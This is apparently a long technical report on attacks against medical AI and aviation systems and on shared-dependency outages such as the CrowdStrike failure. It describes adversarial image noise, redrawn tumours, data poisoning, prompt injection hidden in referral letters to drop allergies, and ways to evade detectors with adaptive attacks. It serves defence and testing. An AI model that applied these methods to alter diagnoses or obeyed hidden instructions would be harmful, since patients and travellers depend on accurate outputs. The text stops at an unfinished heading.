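Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically move the total by only 0.01, a hundred times less. Finlayson and colleagues put the probability of an attack pattern arising by chance at close to zero. So a hospital won't find this weakness by testing its software on grainy or badly exposed images.

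Neural networks are more complicated than this sum, but they respond to very small changes in roughly the same way. An attacker with the weights can calculate which way to nudge each pixel and repeat this until the model's answer changes. A pattern of changes made for one model often works on another trained for the same task, so attackers without the weights can develop the pattern on a substitute model.

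An attacker can also fool a diagnostic model without invisible noise, for example by rotating a photograph of a mole to a carefully chosen angle. No rule fixes the angle at which dermatologists take these photographs. In text, an attacker can replace words with synonyms, such as "back pain" with "lumbago".

### Altered images

The first demonstrations of attacks on medical AI used ordinary classifiers. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) trained separate classifiers to recognise diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and melanoma. They then attacked each one and measured how often it was still right.

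| Images | Eye disease | Collapsed lung | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible noise, attacker has the model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible noise, attacker has a similar model | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Visible patch, attacker has a similar model | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |

The substitute model had the same architecture as the target, which probably made the black-box attacks easier than they would be for a real outsider. The patch is a small, computed picture that works wherever it appears in the image. Someone could stick one to a camera lens, so the image would already contain the attack when the hospital's computers first recorded it.

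Mirsky and colleagues changed what the scan actually shows. Their software cuts a small cube out of a CT scan of the lungs, redraws it with or without a tumour, and pastes it back. Three radiologists who didn't know about the tampering each read 80 scans. Thirty showed healthy lungs with cancer added, 30 came from cancer patients whose tumours the software had erased, and 20 were genuine. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of the added tumours, and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of the erased ones. A prizewinning cancer detector was wrong about all 30 added cancers and 26 of the 30 erased ones. (The paper's text describes the detector as completely fooled, which its own table doesn't quite support.)

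The researchers then explained the attack to the radiologists and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists still judged most of the fakes to be genuine, but this result is rough because there were only five scans of each kind.

With a hospital's permission, the team also hid a small device between a CT scanner and the hospital's network to show that an attacker could reach the scans. Installing it took 30 seconds. The hospital sent its scans in a form that anyone on the line could read, and within ten minutes the device had also picked up the passwords of more than 27 staff.

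Invisible noise fools only the software, so a radiologist who looks at the scan herself has a good chance of catching the error. This attack is therefore most dangerous when no radiologist checks the scan, such as when software clears low-scoring mammograms on its own. If an attacker instead redraws a tumour, the altered scan fools the radiologist too, and a second reader would probably not help.

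Attacks published in 2026 target vision-language models, which write answers to questions about images. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) altered only the background of each image, not the diseased area, so that the model would give the background more weight. They developed the attack using four public image models and tested it on six other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. In one example, the attack changed a model's report on a brain scan from a possible tumour to a normal result.

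The team had a language model grade how far each answer had turned into a wrong but believable diagnosis. On 1,000 images, the average grade was 0.79 for the most vulnerable model, about 0.48 for Gemini and about 0.39 for a small medical model trained to reason. These grades don't show what share of diagnoses changed. The paper overstates its lead on GPT-5 by describing its combined score of 0.41 as nearly double the best rival's, when its table gives one rival 0.33. Three medical interns, supervised by a senior doctor, rated the images, which is weak evidence for the conclusion that the attack can deceive experts.

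Some vision-language models use a tokenizer to convert a picture into a sequence of codes before processing it, and several models can share the same tokenizer. In *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026) attacked a tokenizer by using its published weights to calculate tiny image changes. They didn't need the question, the correct answer or the language model. When they gave the altered images to LLaVA-Med, a medical model that uses this tokenizer, only about 1% of its answers remained correct. It reported advanced diabetic eye disease in a healthy retina, described a malignant mole as benign and identified a chest X-ray as an abdomen.

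The researchers used only 20 images from each of three collections, but an effect this large is unlikely to be an accident of sampling. They also warn that ordinary compression or transmission errors might do the same, but this is less convincing because random changes of the same maximum size did no harm in their own test. A hospital choosing among the four tokenizers by their accuracy on unaltered images would have picked the medical one, which was also the most vulnerable to attack.

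### Generated but plausible scans

Attackers have no reason to limit how much each pixel may change, as researchers do for convenience. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to redraw whole X-rays, adjusting its text input rather than the pixels until the redrawn X-ray misled a classifier. The resulting changes look like natural variation between X-rays instead of added noise.

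The AUC of classifiers that look for several diseases fell from around 0.8 to between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. A clinician compared the redrawn X-rays with the originals. The clinician's reading stayed the same in 95.9% of cases for a single disease, a partly collapsed lung, but in only 73.8% for several diseases.

That second figure weakens the result because in about a quarter of those images the generator had changed something a clinician considered medically relevant, so the classifier may have been right to change its answer. The single-disease result is stronger evidence that a classifier can fail on an image a person reads correctly. However, those classifiers were mediocre even before the attack, with AUCs between 0.68 and 0.79, and the attack used their internal calculations.

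### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning happens before the hospital receives the model. Developers train language models on huge collections of text from the web, where anyone can publish. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced a small part of a widely used training collection with medical misinformation. When they replaced just 0.001% of the text, the models were more likely to repeat medical errors.

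The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical tests, so a hospital that chose a model by its test scores would have had no warning. The researchers caught about 92% of the harmful content by checking the models' statements against a database of established medical relationships. This check works on the output, so a hospital can use it without knowing anything about the training data.

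An attacker can also edit a finished model. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes how the makers of PoisonGPT changed an openly available language model to give false information about chosen subjects. They then put it on a popular model-sharing site to show that people might download it without knowing it had been changed. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) reported in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* that medical models share this weakness. A hospital that downloads a model should at least confirm that the file matches the one its developer released.

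Anyone able to alter many of a hospital's past records could in principle influence a model that can retrain on them, such as Epic's second sepsis model. Testing every retrained version on stored cases with confirmed diagnoses would catch a general loss of accuracy, as long as the training process has no access to those cases. But the test could easily miss a model that errs only when an image contains a particular mark, because the stored cases wouldn't contain the mark.

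### Instructions hidden in clinical material

Prompt injection requires the least skill and access, and almost anyone can send a hospital a letter. A language model receives the hospital's instructions and the patient's documents as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them. A line in a referral letter can therefore change the model's summary, even if the line is hidden in white type on a white page.

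In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann and colleagues (2025) hid instructions in medical images and ran 594 attacks on four leading models of the time, all of which were susceptible. The researchers didn't need the models' weights, and the hidden text was hard for people to notice. Those models are now out of date, so the study doesn't establish whether a hospital's current model is as easy to fool or whether its supplier has solved the problem.

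*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* points out that ordinary users have written prompts that get round the safeguards developers build into commercial models. Those users attack the chatbot they are talking to, whereas an instruction hidden in a letter attacks a chatbot that someone else is using.

Staff can easily use a copy of the system to test whether instructions planted in a letter change the AI's summary. They can take old letters with known contents and add an instruction to leave out an allergy, placing it in the main text of some letters and in a footer, an attachment or an image in others. They then count how many summaries lack the allergy. They should repeat the test after each update.

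Limiting what the software can do is a better protection than trying to spot every suspicious sentence. A hidden instruction can make a summariser that only displays text produce a misleading summary, but if the summariser can also change prescriptions, the same instruction can change treatment before anyone reads it. The hospital can also copy allergies and current drugs directly from the structured record, so that the language model cannot omit them.

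### Protecting the images and the model

The most dependable defence for images is to check, without using the AI, whether a scan has changed since it was taken. Finlayson and colleagues propose that the scanner calculate a hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters a single pixel, and store it separately at the moment of capture. The hospital recalculates the hash just before the software processes the scan, and a different code means the image has changed.

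A hash would expose invisible noise, a redrawn tumour or a generated X-ray, provided the attacker cannot also replace the stored hash. It cannot expose a patch on the lens, or tampering inside the scanner before the scanner calculates the hash. Legitimate compression and resizing also change the hash, so the hospital has to record those steps and calculate a new hash after each one. Old equipment may not support these steps. Mirsky and colleagues learned that hospitals often leave image traffic unencrypted because old equipment may not support encryption either.

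Keeping a model secret gives it only limited protection. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, attacked commercial vision-language models without querying them, using images prepared on a public model. Older attacks often failed to carry over from one model to another because different models rely on different parts of an image. The researchers succeeded more often by concentrating on the parts that matter most to a description of the image. Their images weren't medical, but Ghosh and colleagues' attack used public models in much the same way.

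Developers can also train a model on attacked images with the correct labels. Pal and colleagues tried this with a classifier that looks for several diseases and had an AUC of 0.80 on unaltered X-rays. Its AUC under attack rose from 0.44 to 0.54 when 75% of the added training samples were attacked images. Blurring or compressing the images first barely helped.

This kind of training can also make a model less accurate on ordinary patients. At the cancer rates in the Swedish MASAI trial, a department that screens 120,000 women a year would miss roughly ten more cancers a year for each percentage point of sensitivity it lost, even if no one ever attacked its software. Few people have a motive to fool breast-screening software, so the training seems likely to do more harm than good there.

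### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence can look excellent because the attack used to test it wasn't designed to beat it. A real attacker may read about the defence, buy the same product and look for a way round it. Researchers call this an adaptive attack, and it often defeats defences that did well in the earlier test.

Loughzali and colleagues tested six defences for tokenizers, and none fixed every failure. With three versions that involved retraining, classifiers kept an AUC between 0.86 and nearly 1.00 when the attacker ignored the retraining. When the attacker included the defence in its calculations, the AUC fell to about zero for three of the four tokenizers. An AUC of zero means that every diseased image scored lower than every healthy one.

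A mathematical guarantee can also mislead. One of the six defences can certify that no sufficiently small change to an image will alter the classifier's answer, but the answer may still be wrong. A classifier that gave every patient the same diagnosis would also pass this test. With one tokenizer, the defence certified at least 98% of the images in two collections, although the classifier was right exactly half the time.

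A detector published in October 2026 needs the same scrutiny. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) add faint random noise to each incoming image and run the classifier again. The score should barely change for an ordinary image but move back towards the right answer for an attacked one, so the detector flags any image whose score changes a lot.

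They report detecting up to 99.8% of attacks, but that is the best result from 36 combinations of model, image type and attack. The average was 94.8%, with false alarms on 3.0% of clean images. They left out images the classifier already got wrong and attacks that failed to change its answer. With those included, detection for one chest X-ray model fell to 86.1%. The drop is less damaging than it looks, since missing a failed attack does little harm.

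The lack of an adaptive attack is much more serious. In the paper's conclusion, the researchers cite an "inability to craft an adaptive attack" as a strength, but they didn't try to make one. They reason that it is hard to make an attack that survives random noise. Yet in 2018 Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues had already built patches that survived random changes of position, angle and size, by averaging over many such changes while calculating the patch. An attacker could average over random noise in the same way. The detector's developers accept that patches could get past it, and rely on people to notice them.

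Their attacks also stopped as soon as the classifier's answer changed, so each image ended up only just past the decision boundary. In the simple classifier with 10,000 pixels, random noise of 3% would move the total by about 0.03. That could easily push an image from −0.01 back above zero, but would almost never do so for one at −0.4. Real networks don't follow this sum exactly, but an attacker who knew about the detector would have good reason to keep altering the image after the answer changed. The 94.8% figure therefore applies only to attackers who don't know about the detector or don't adjust to it.

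The false alarms would be a burden even if the detector caught every attack. A department that screens 500 women a day would get about 15 false alarms daily. If attackers targeted one scan in 100,000, staff would have to investigate about 3,000 clean scans for every real attack, and they would probably soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

A hospital should ask a supplier who tested the defence, whether the testers knew fully how it worked, and how many diagnoses the attacks still changed. The supplier should also report the false alarm rate from the same test, because a detector can catch every attack by flagging every image. If nobody has tried an adaptive attack, the hospital should plan as though the defence didn't exist.

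### Whether anyone has attacked a clinical model

Finlayson, who did much to draw attention to these attacks, considers distribution shift, misleading cues and bias bigger problems for medical AI. Asked whether the attacks were the biggest problem, he answered "Nowhere close!" He also doubts that many people would use the attacks to hurt patients. By 2019, researchers had known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade, but few people had seemed motivated to do it.

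Criminals who break into a hospital's network can also make money more easily by locking its files and demanding a ransom, which doesn't require training an image generator or working out which scans to change. Ransomware attacks are well documented and can delay care for many patients at once. Secretly altering scans makes more sense for someone who wants to harm a particular person or collect an insurance payment, and such people are probably much rarer.

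In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that sophisticated adversarial attacks had "yet to be found in the health care context". The attack studies from 2026 report laboratory experiments and cite no real case. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska write that attackers increasingly target diagnostic AI, but they name no incident. The closest documented example is still choosing billing codes to satisfy an insurer's software, which Finlayson argues is already a simple adversarial attack.

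This would be more reassuring if hospitals were looking for attacks. An attacked scan looks normal, and staff who discovered the missed cancer months later would probably attribute it to an ordinary AI error. Without a hash recorded when the scan was taken, they would have little chance of proving that someone had tampered with it.

The sceptics' case is strongest for invisible noise, because adding it takes skill and usually a break-in, and weakest for prompt injection, because an attacker only needs to send a letter containing hidden instructions. A hospital with a limited budget should therefore start by encrypting its image traffic and restricting who can reach the archive, which also helps protect against theft and extortion. It should then test its language models with hidden instructions, which takes a few hours of staff time. Elaborate defences against invisible noise can wait, unless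 the hospital lets software act on images that nobody looks at.

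## Testing aircraft and air traffic systems against deliberate attack

Nobody has documented a real attack on a hospital's diagnostic model, but airliners encounter interference with their navigation signals every day. It comes mainly from armed forces, often trying to misdirect drones, and the airliners are usually not the target. Almost all the affected equipment is conventional, so these incidents are only indirect evidence of how a learned component would perform. But future learned components will receive many of the same signals, and the incidents show how far the effects of one false signal can spread.

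### The signals that aircraft and controllers rely on

A receiver can authenticate a signal by confirming who sent it, usually by checking a digital signature that only the real sender could have made. Most radio signals in civil aviation have no such signature.

| Source | What it provides | Can the receiver confirm the sender? |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation satellites | Position and exact time | Not on today's airliners |
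| Position broadcasts (ADS-B) | Each aircraft's own report of where it is | No |
| Transponder replies | Identity and height, for radar and collision avoidance | No |
| Voice radio | Instructions from controllers | No, though a pilot may notice an odd voice or order |
| Ground beacons and landing beams | Distance, bearing and the path to the runway | No |
| Inertial sensors | Movement, measured inside the aircraft | There is no outside signal to fake |
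| Cameras | A view of the runway or other traffic | No, and someone can alter the scene itself |

Satellite signals are the easiest to overpower because they travel more than 20,000 kilometres and arrive very weak. Jamming overpowers them, so the receiver loses its position and the crew usually notices at once. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeit signals that make the receiver calculate a wrong position or time. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin for airlines and controllers, rates spoofing as the greater risk because crews may take longer to detect it.

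An aircraft using ADS-B broadcasts the position it gets from its satellite receiver. If that position is false, controllers and nearby aircraft can receive the same error. Radar is a better check because it measures the aircraft's position instead of relying on the broadcast.

### The scale of jamming and spoofing

IATA, the airlines' trade association, collects flight data from more than 300 operators. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives the rate at which their aircraft lost the GPS signal:

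| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

The rate seems to have levelled off in 2025, but these figures can omit spoofing because a spoofed receiver still has a signal. IATA is still developing a measure for spoofing. Incident reports suggest that spoofing is growing faster than jamming. Between 2023 and 2025, reported spoofing rose by 193% and reported jamming by 67% (IATA, 2026).

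Some of that rise could come from pilots reporting more often, since they report so little. According to slides from a September 2026 workshop held by ICAO (2026), the United Nations' aviation agency, pilots report between 2.6% and 8.1% of detected interference, which would make the true number of events 12 to 38 times the reported number. A manager at Honeywell, quoted in Aviation Week's *Spoofing*, put the multiple at 50 for spoofing. Honeywell sells equipment to counter spoofing, but the manager's estimate isn't drastically higher than the ICAO range.

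A researcher quoted in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) says about 900 flights a day encounter interference. That is less than 1% of the roughly 106,000 daily flights worldwide. IATA's rate is much higher, partly because one flight can lose the signal several times.

A world average is a poor guide to how much interference an airline will face near a war. TRT World's *Russian GPS jamming disrupted 123,000 flights over Baltic airspace* reports that interference affected nearly 123,000 flights over the Baltic in the first four months of 2025, and 27.4% of the region's flights that April. The count comes from six European states' report to ICAO, also described in *Interference in European Skies* (2025) from the University of Texas's Radionavigation Laboratory. By 25 November 2026, EASA was listing 43 airspace regions, including Ankara and Yangon, as the most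 affected in the previous week.

Interference also occurs far from any front line. Dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands and nearby airspace had GPS trouble on 9 November 2026, according to *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands* (Noëth, 2026). In 2022, spoofing around Dallas delayed more than 230 departures, according to *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* from GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The GAO report also describes a truck driver who accidentally disrupted GPS at Newark Airport in 2012, so a lost signal doesn't prove that anyone meant to harm aviation.

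### False warnings in the cockpit

The most alarming effect comes from the terrain warning system, which is conventional software. It looks up the aircraft's position in a stored map of the ground and warns the crew if they are flying towards ground higher than the aircraft. If a false signal places the aircraft among mountains, the system sounds a warning to pull up, even when the aircraft is safely over the sea.

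EASA reports that some crews have responded to a "pull up" warning by climbing steeply without first telling controllers. The aircraft may be climbing towards other traffic, and because its equipment gives the "pull up" warning priority over traffic alerts, a false warning about terrain can suppress a real one about another aircraft.

Ignoring the warning is dangerous too, because the next one may be real. One pilot told Hunt that crews sometimes switch the terrain alarm off. Ron Hay, head of the international federation of pilots' associations, fears that pilots will stop trusting critical warnings as false ones become normal.

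*A View from the Cockpit* supports that fear with a simulator experiment in which 30 Airbus A320 pilots faced attacks on collision avoidance, terrain warning and the landing beam. The attacks led to missed approaches, avoidance manoeuvres and diversions, and at least a third of the pilots switched off a safety system that was under attack. Switching it off was often a sensible response to a stream of false alarms, but it removed the protection for the rest of the flight, so even a brief attack could leave the aircraft unprotected after it ended.

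The effects can last well after an aircraft leaves the area of interference. In a sample of about 370,000 flights that IATA examined, receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover. Another analysis, in the ICAO slides, followed 397 transatlantic flights that had been spoofed over the Black Sea. About 74% broadcast a usable position again on leaving the area, but about 10% were still broadcasting the worst quality code when they reached the ocean. That code means the position could be wrong by more than 20 nautical miles, and there are few ground beacons in that airspace to check it against.

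Even so, EASA does not consider this an unsafe condition that would justify mandatory action, and its bulletin contains only recommendations. That seems defensible as long as crews have other ways to navigate.

### False aircraft and the TCAS collision-avoidance system

TCAS, the conventional collision-avoidance system on airliners, queries the transponders of nearby aircraft for their altitude and measures their distance. If another aircraft comes too close, TCAS orders the pilots to climb or descend. This order overrides air traffic control because an emergency leaves no time for discussion, which makes the system attractive to an attacker. *On Perception and Reality in Wireless Air Traffic Communications Security* (2016) pointed out that a false aircraft could trigger an order that controllers are not allowed to interfere with.

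In later simulations, attackers triggered an alert in 44% of cases, and in 79% at lower altitudes. Each alert moved the aircraft by an average of 590 feet. Controllers commonly keep aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically, so one false alert could remove more than half of that separation.

In *On a Collision Course* (2024), Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues extended the work from simulation to radio attacks on TCAS. In January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published an advisory, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, which covers version 7.1 and all earlier versions and rates the severity at 7.1 out of 10. It describes two flaws that let an attacker make false aircraft appear or disable the avoidance orders by interfering with a setting.

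Airlines can fix only the second flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2024-11166*, a copy of the official record, lists two remedies: a newer transponder or a move to ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS. The advisory offered no remedy for false aircraft, since TCAS has to accept signals from any nearby transponder, including those on aircraft it has not encountered before.

Officials treated both flaws as a laboratory problem. Then on 1 March 2025, several aircraft near Reagan National Airport in Washington received collision alerts for traffic that wasn't there. Researchers who analysed public flight data argued in 2026 that this was a live attack on TCAS. Soon after the event, Senator Ted Cruz had instead blamed counter-drone equipment that the Navy and Secret Service were testing. If he is right, the testers transmitted on purpose but did not intend to trigger alerts on airliners. Either way, the alerts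 occurred outside a laboratory, so the official assessment now looks too optimistic.

### What learned components add

None of these incidents depended on machine learning. The receivers and warning systems applied their rules correctly to false inputs, much as MCAS did with a faulty sensor. Replacing the rules with a neural network would leave that weakness in place and add another, because an attacker could also look for inputs that are almost correct but make the network fail.

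In one simple design for a camera-based landing aid, for example, a network finds the edges of the runway in the picture, and geometry converts the runway's apparent width into a distance. A runway 45 metres wide and 3 kilometres away appears about 57 pixels wide to a camera with 4,000 pixels across a 60-degree view. If an attacker makes the network place the edges six pixels too far apart, the calculated distance drops to about 2,700 metres. On a normal three-degree approach, the system would then calculate that the aircraft was about 15 metres too high and bring it down by that much.

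The attacker might try to fool the system with a pattern on the ground or on the lens, as a computed patch can fool a diagnostic classifier. But an aircraft is harder to fool than a program that looks at one still image, because the pattern has to keep working as the runway grows in the picture. A radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, could also expose a 15-metre error.

Testing one picture at a time is not enough, because each small steering error changes what the camera sees next, and errors that look harmless in single pictures can add up. In 2020 Kyle Julian and colleagues at Stanford University simulated a taxiing aircraft steered by a neural network that used camera images. They searched for the most likely series of small image disturbances that would make the aircraft fail, and found some that did.

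Networks that do not use camera images have the same weakness. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex, their method for checking small collision-avoidance networks, to look for slight input changes that would alter a network's advice. They found such changes for some encounters and proved that, for others, no change up to a given size would alter the advice. Such a proof rules out attacks that use small changes in those encounters, but it does not protect against a false aircraft, because that is a large change to the input.

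Learned traffic-planning tools are probably less attractive targets. If such a tool uses live aircraft positions, false ones could make it delay flights unnecessarily. Controllers would still direct the aircraft, so the likely harm is disruption, but the risk grows if they come to accept the tool's proposed solutions to conflicts without checking them. Training data could also be poisoned, and this might not require an attacker. Recordings of recent traffic contain spoofed tracks, including aircraft that appear to circle near Smolensk, and a model trained on unfiltered recordings could learn to treat such tracks as normal.

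Machine learning could also help detect false signals. A model could combine signal strength, clock errors and sudden turns to recognise patterns that no single rule would catch. Its alarms would be more reliable where interference is more common. Assuming, for illustration, that its sensitivity and specificity were both 99%, about 97% of its alarms would be correct at the Baltic's April 2025 rate of interference. At the world average of 900 flights in 106,000, about 46% would be correct. The model would also need testing against an attacker who knows how it works, so it makes more sense as an addition to physical cross-checks than as a replacement for them.

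### A false position that the cross-check catches

Inertial navigation starts from a known position and adds up every movement the aircraft makes. Nobody can spoof it by radio, but small measurement errors build up, here by at most 2 kilometres for each hour of flight. A ground beacon gives the aircraft's distance from a known point, here to within 1 kilometre after correction for height.

Two hours after its last good satellite position, the aircraft is 50 kilometres east of one beacon and 60 kilometres south of another. A spoofed signal puts it 30 kilometres too far east, and drift has put the inertial position 3 kilometres too far south. The navigation software can calculate the expected distance to each beacon from each of these two positions.

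| Source | Distance to western beacon | Distance to northern beacon |
|---|---|---|
| Measured by the beacons | 50.0 km | 60.0 km |
| Implied by the inertial position | 50.1 km | 63.0 km |
| Implied by the satellite position | 80.0 km | 67.1 km |

The inertial position agrees with the beacons to within the 4 kilometres of drift that the crew should expect after two hours, plus beacon error. The satellite position differs from one beacon's reading by 30 kilometres and from the other's by 7. Because the inertial system and the beacons work in different ways and still agree, the crew should stop using the satellite position.

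A speed check would probably have caught this too. A jump of 30 kilometres in ten seconds would imply a speed of 10,800 kilometres per hour, and EASA looks for impossible speeds in ADS-B data as a sign of spoofing. But an attacker could move the false position slowly. At 2 kilometres per hour, the error would never be distinguishable from ordinary inertial drift, though the beacons would begin to reveal it after about half an hour.

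### A false position that every source repeats

Many aircraft use satellite positions to correct drift in their inertial navigation systems. This works well in normal conditions, but it makes the inertial position dependent on the satellite one. EASA lists errors in these combined positions among the symptoms of spoofing.

This time the false position drifts away from the true one by half a kilometre a minute. Once a minute, the software moves the inertial position a tenth of the way towards the satellite position, and it raises an alarm if the two differ by more than 6 kilometres. (The numbers are invented, and real systems use more elaborate corrections.)

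Each correction is a tenth of the gap, so the corrections grow as the gap grows. When the gap reaches 5 kilometres, the correction is half a kilometre, which cancels the next minute's drift, so the gap stops growing and the alarm never sounds. After an hour, the satellite position is 30 kilometres wrong and the corrected inertial position is more than 25 kilometres wrong. Without the corrections, the alarm would have sounded after about 12 minutes.

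Other instruments would seem to confirm the error because they rely on the same false position measurement. The cockpit map and the terrain warning system use it, and ADS-B sends it to the controller. Without radar, a controller asked to confirm the aircraft's position would repeat the false one to the crew.

A manufacturer can find these shared inputs on a test bench. Engineers feed a false position into the satellite receiver by cable, so that the signal doesn't reach real aircraft, and record every display, warning and broadcast that changes. Any output that changes depends on the receiver, so it cannot be used to check the receiver's position. Engineers should repeat the test with a false time, which can disrupt clocks, fuel calculations and text messages between pilots and controllers. These tests are a direct way to assess what happens when several systems are affected together, as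 EASA asks manufacturers to do.

The same test should include learned components. A camera that matches the ground below to a stored map could give a position without any radio signal, so it would be a useful independent source. But if the software uses the satellite position to choose which part of the map to search, a false satellite signal could send it to the wrong part. A run-time monitor has the same problem if it checks a learned component against the satellite receiver that the component itself uses.

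### Defences available now and later

Receivers already have one plausibility check, which is to compare the satellites' signals and look for any that disagree with the rest. This works well when one satellite is faulty, but according to Aviation Week it can fail when a spoofer counterfeits all the signals consistently.

Authentication would be a stronger defence, because a receiver could reject any signal without a valid signature. But it would not stop jamming, and an attacker could still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them late. Antennas that ignore signals from the direction of a jammer would help with both problems. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) schedules the study and standardisation of both defences for after 2030. Until then, the plan relies mainly on procedures to contain the threat.

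A draft standard for new receivers, due for consultation in 2026 or 2027, may bring a simpler improvement sooner. It would require receivers to recover once they leave the affected area. That would have helped the roughly 40 flights that reached the Atlantic without a usable position, although airlines would still have to buy and fit the new receivers.

Better alerts require monitoring for interference, but EASA and EUROCONTROL said in February 2026 that real-time monitoring tools were unavailable. The FAA also lacks them, and its officials cited the budget when GAO asked why. The FAA can investigate an incident only after someone reports it, so it may miss most incidents if pilots report fewer than one in ten. GAO made nine recommendations, starting with a full assessment of the threats. Some suppliers now offer cockpit maps of recent interference, and EASA supports their use.

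For the next few years, most of the protection has to come from crews and controllers. In its July 2026 bulletin, EASA recommends standard phrases for them. A crew would say "GNSS pull up" to tell a controller that it is climbing because of a terrain warning linked to satellite navigation, and "request time check" to ask for the correct time when the aircraft's clocks look wrong. Before a flight into an affected area, airlines should also make sure that backup equipment works and does not depend on satellites. IATA wants crews to check their position with controllers before they try to fix the equipment, which is sound advice where the controller has radar.

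These procedures need ground beacons, which aviation has been removing because satellite navigation made them look like an unnecessary expense. Some areas now have few left. European rules also restrict the use of conventional procedures from 2030, though EASA plans to revise those rules. A rarely used beacon costs money every year, but it is one of the few defences that work against both jamming and spoofing with equipment airliners already carry. An airline or authority adding a camera-based landing system should treat it as an extra source, and keep the beacons until tests with false signals have shown that the camera still works without satellites.

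## Finding failures that strike many hospitals or airlines at once

One false satellite signal can mislead every aircraft within range, because they all rely on the same satellites. Hospitals and airlines also share cloud servers, security programs and AI models, often without knowing who else uses them. When one of these fails, it disrupts everyone who depends on it at once. The best-documented failures of this kind involve conventional software, but AI products run on the same computers and add some shared components of their own.

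### The CrowdStrike failure

CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon, which monitors an organisation's computers for signs of an attack. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, and starts early each time the machine boots. A fault there can crash the machine, and it may crash again when restarted.

Falcon receives frequent updates with new rules for spotting attackers. One type of rule could compare 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that earlier rules accepted anything in the 21st place, so Falcon never read it. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a rule that needed the 21st piece. Falcon read past the end of its list, which crashed Windows.

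CrowdStrike had checked the rule beforehand, but the checking program was written as if Falcon would supply all 21 pieces, and engineers' earlier tests had used only rules that accepted anything in the 21st place. All of these checks therefore missed the same mistake. The company also sent the update to all the affected customers at once. It has since begun to release such updates in stages and to let customers choose when to install them.

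Falcon contains learned components, but the faulty rule was separate from them, so this was a failure of conventional software. The update was live for 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. It crashed about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. Repairs took much longer because staff had to visit each crashed computer. Ten days later, about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were running again.

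No public body tracks which hospitals' computers are working, so Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, estimated the damage remotely. To detect ransomware attacks, they were already scanning the internet addresses of hospitals that use Epic's records software, and they looked for services that had stopped responding. Of the 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34%) had disruptions right after CrowdStrike's update.

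The researchers then sorted 1,098 disrupted services by function. They classed 239 as directly involved in patient care, including fetal monitoring, scan viewing and staff access to records. Another 169 supported hospital operations, such as staff rotas. More than half were unrelated to care or could not be identified. About 58% of services were back within six hours and 8% took more than two days, though these percentages seem to cover only about half of the 1,098.

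The figure of 759 could be too high or too low. An internet address can stop responding while nurses can still open records, and the scans easily miss services behind firewalls or in the cloud. The strongest evidence comes from the portals through which other programs read hospital records, where the researchers counted 128 failures on 19 July, compared with about six on an ordinary day before it. But address scans alone flagged 460 of the 759 hospitals, and the paper gives no comparison with ordinary days for those. The researchers also had no data on whether patients were harmed.

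That same morning, American, Delta, United, Spirit and Allegiant grounded their flights for a time. Koenig (2024) reported that the outage hit check-in and the software that calculates an aircraft's weight, which crews need before take-off. By Monday morning, US airlines had cancelled 8,500 flights and delayed 35,000, according to FOX Business' *Delta faces flight delays, cancellations days after global tech outage*.

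Delta accounted for 4,500 of those cancellations, and its total passed 7,000 before normal service resumed on 25 July. Its competitors recovered much sooner. Delta's crew-tracking software could not keep up with the number of changes, so the airline struggled to match crews with aircraft even after most of its computers were working again. The airlines had the same failure at the same hour, but how long the disruption lasted depended heavily on each airline's own systems.

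### The attack on Collins Aerospace

In September 2025 criminals attacked Collins Aerospace with ransomware. The company supplies airports with MUSE, conventional check-in and boarding software that lets several airlines share desks and gates. Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin all had trouble at once, although they have different owners. Staff in Brussels checked passengers in by hand, and the airport asked airlines to cancel about half of one day's departures.

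The airports reached MUSE through a shared private network. One security company, judging from outside, took the spread of the outage as a sign that the attackers had got into that network. Passengers could be stuck even if their airline's own computers were working, because the desks used a system run by the airport's supplier. An airline that listed only its own contracts might therefore have missed its dependence on Collins.

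### The AI outages of 3 September 2026

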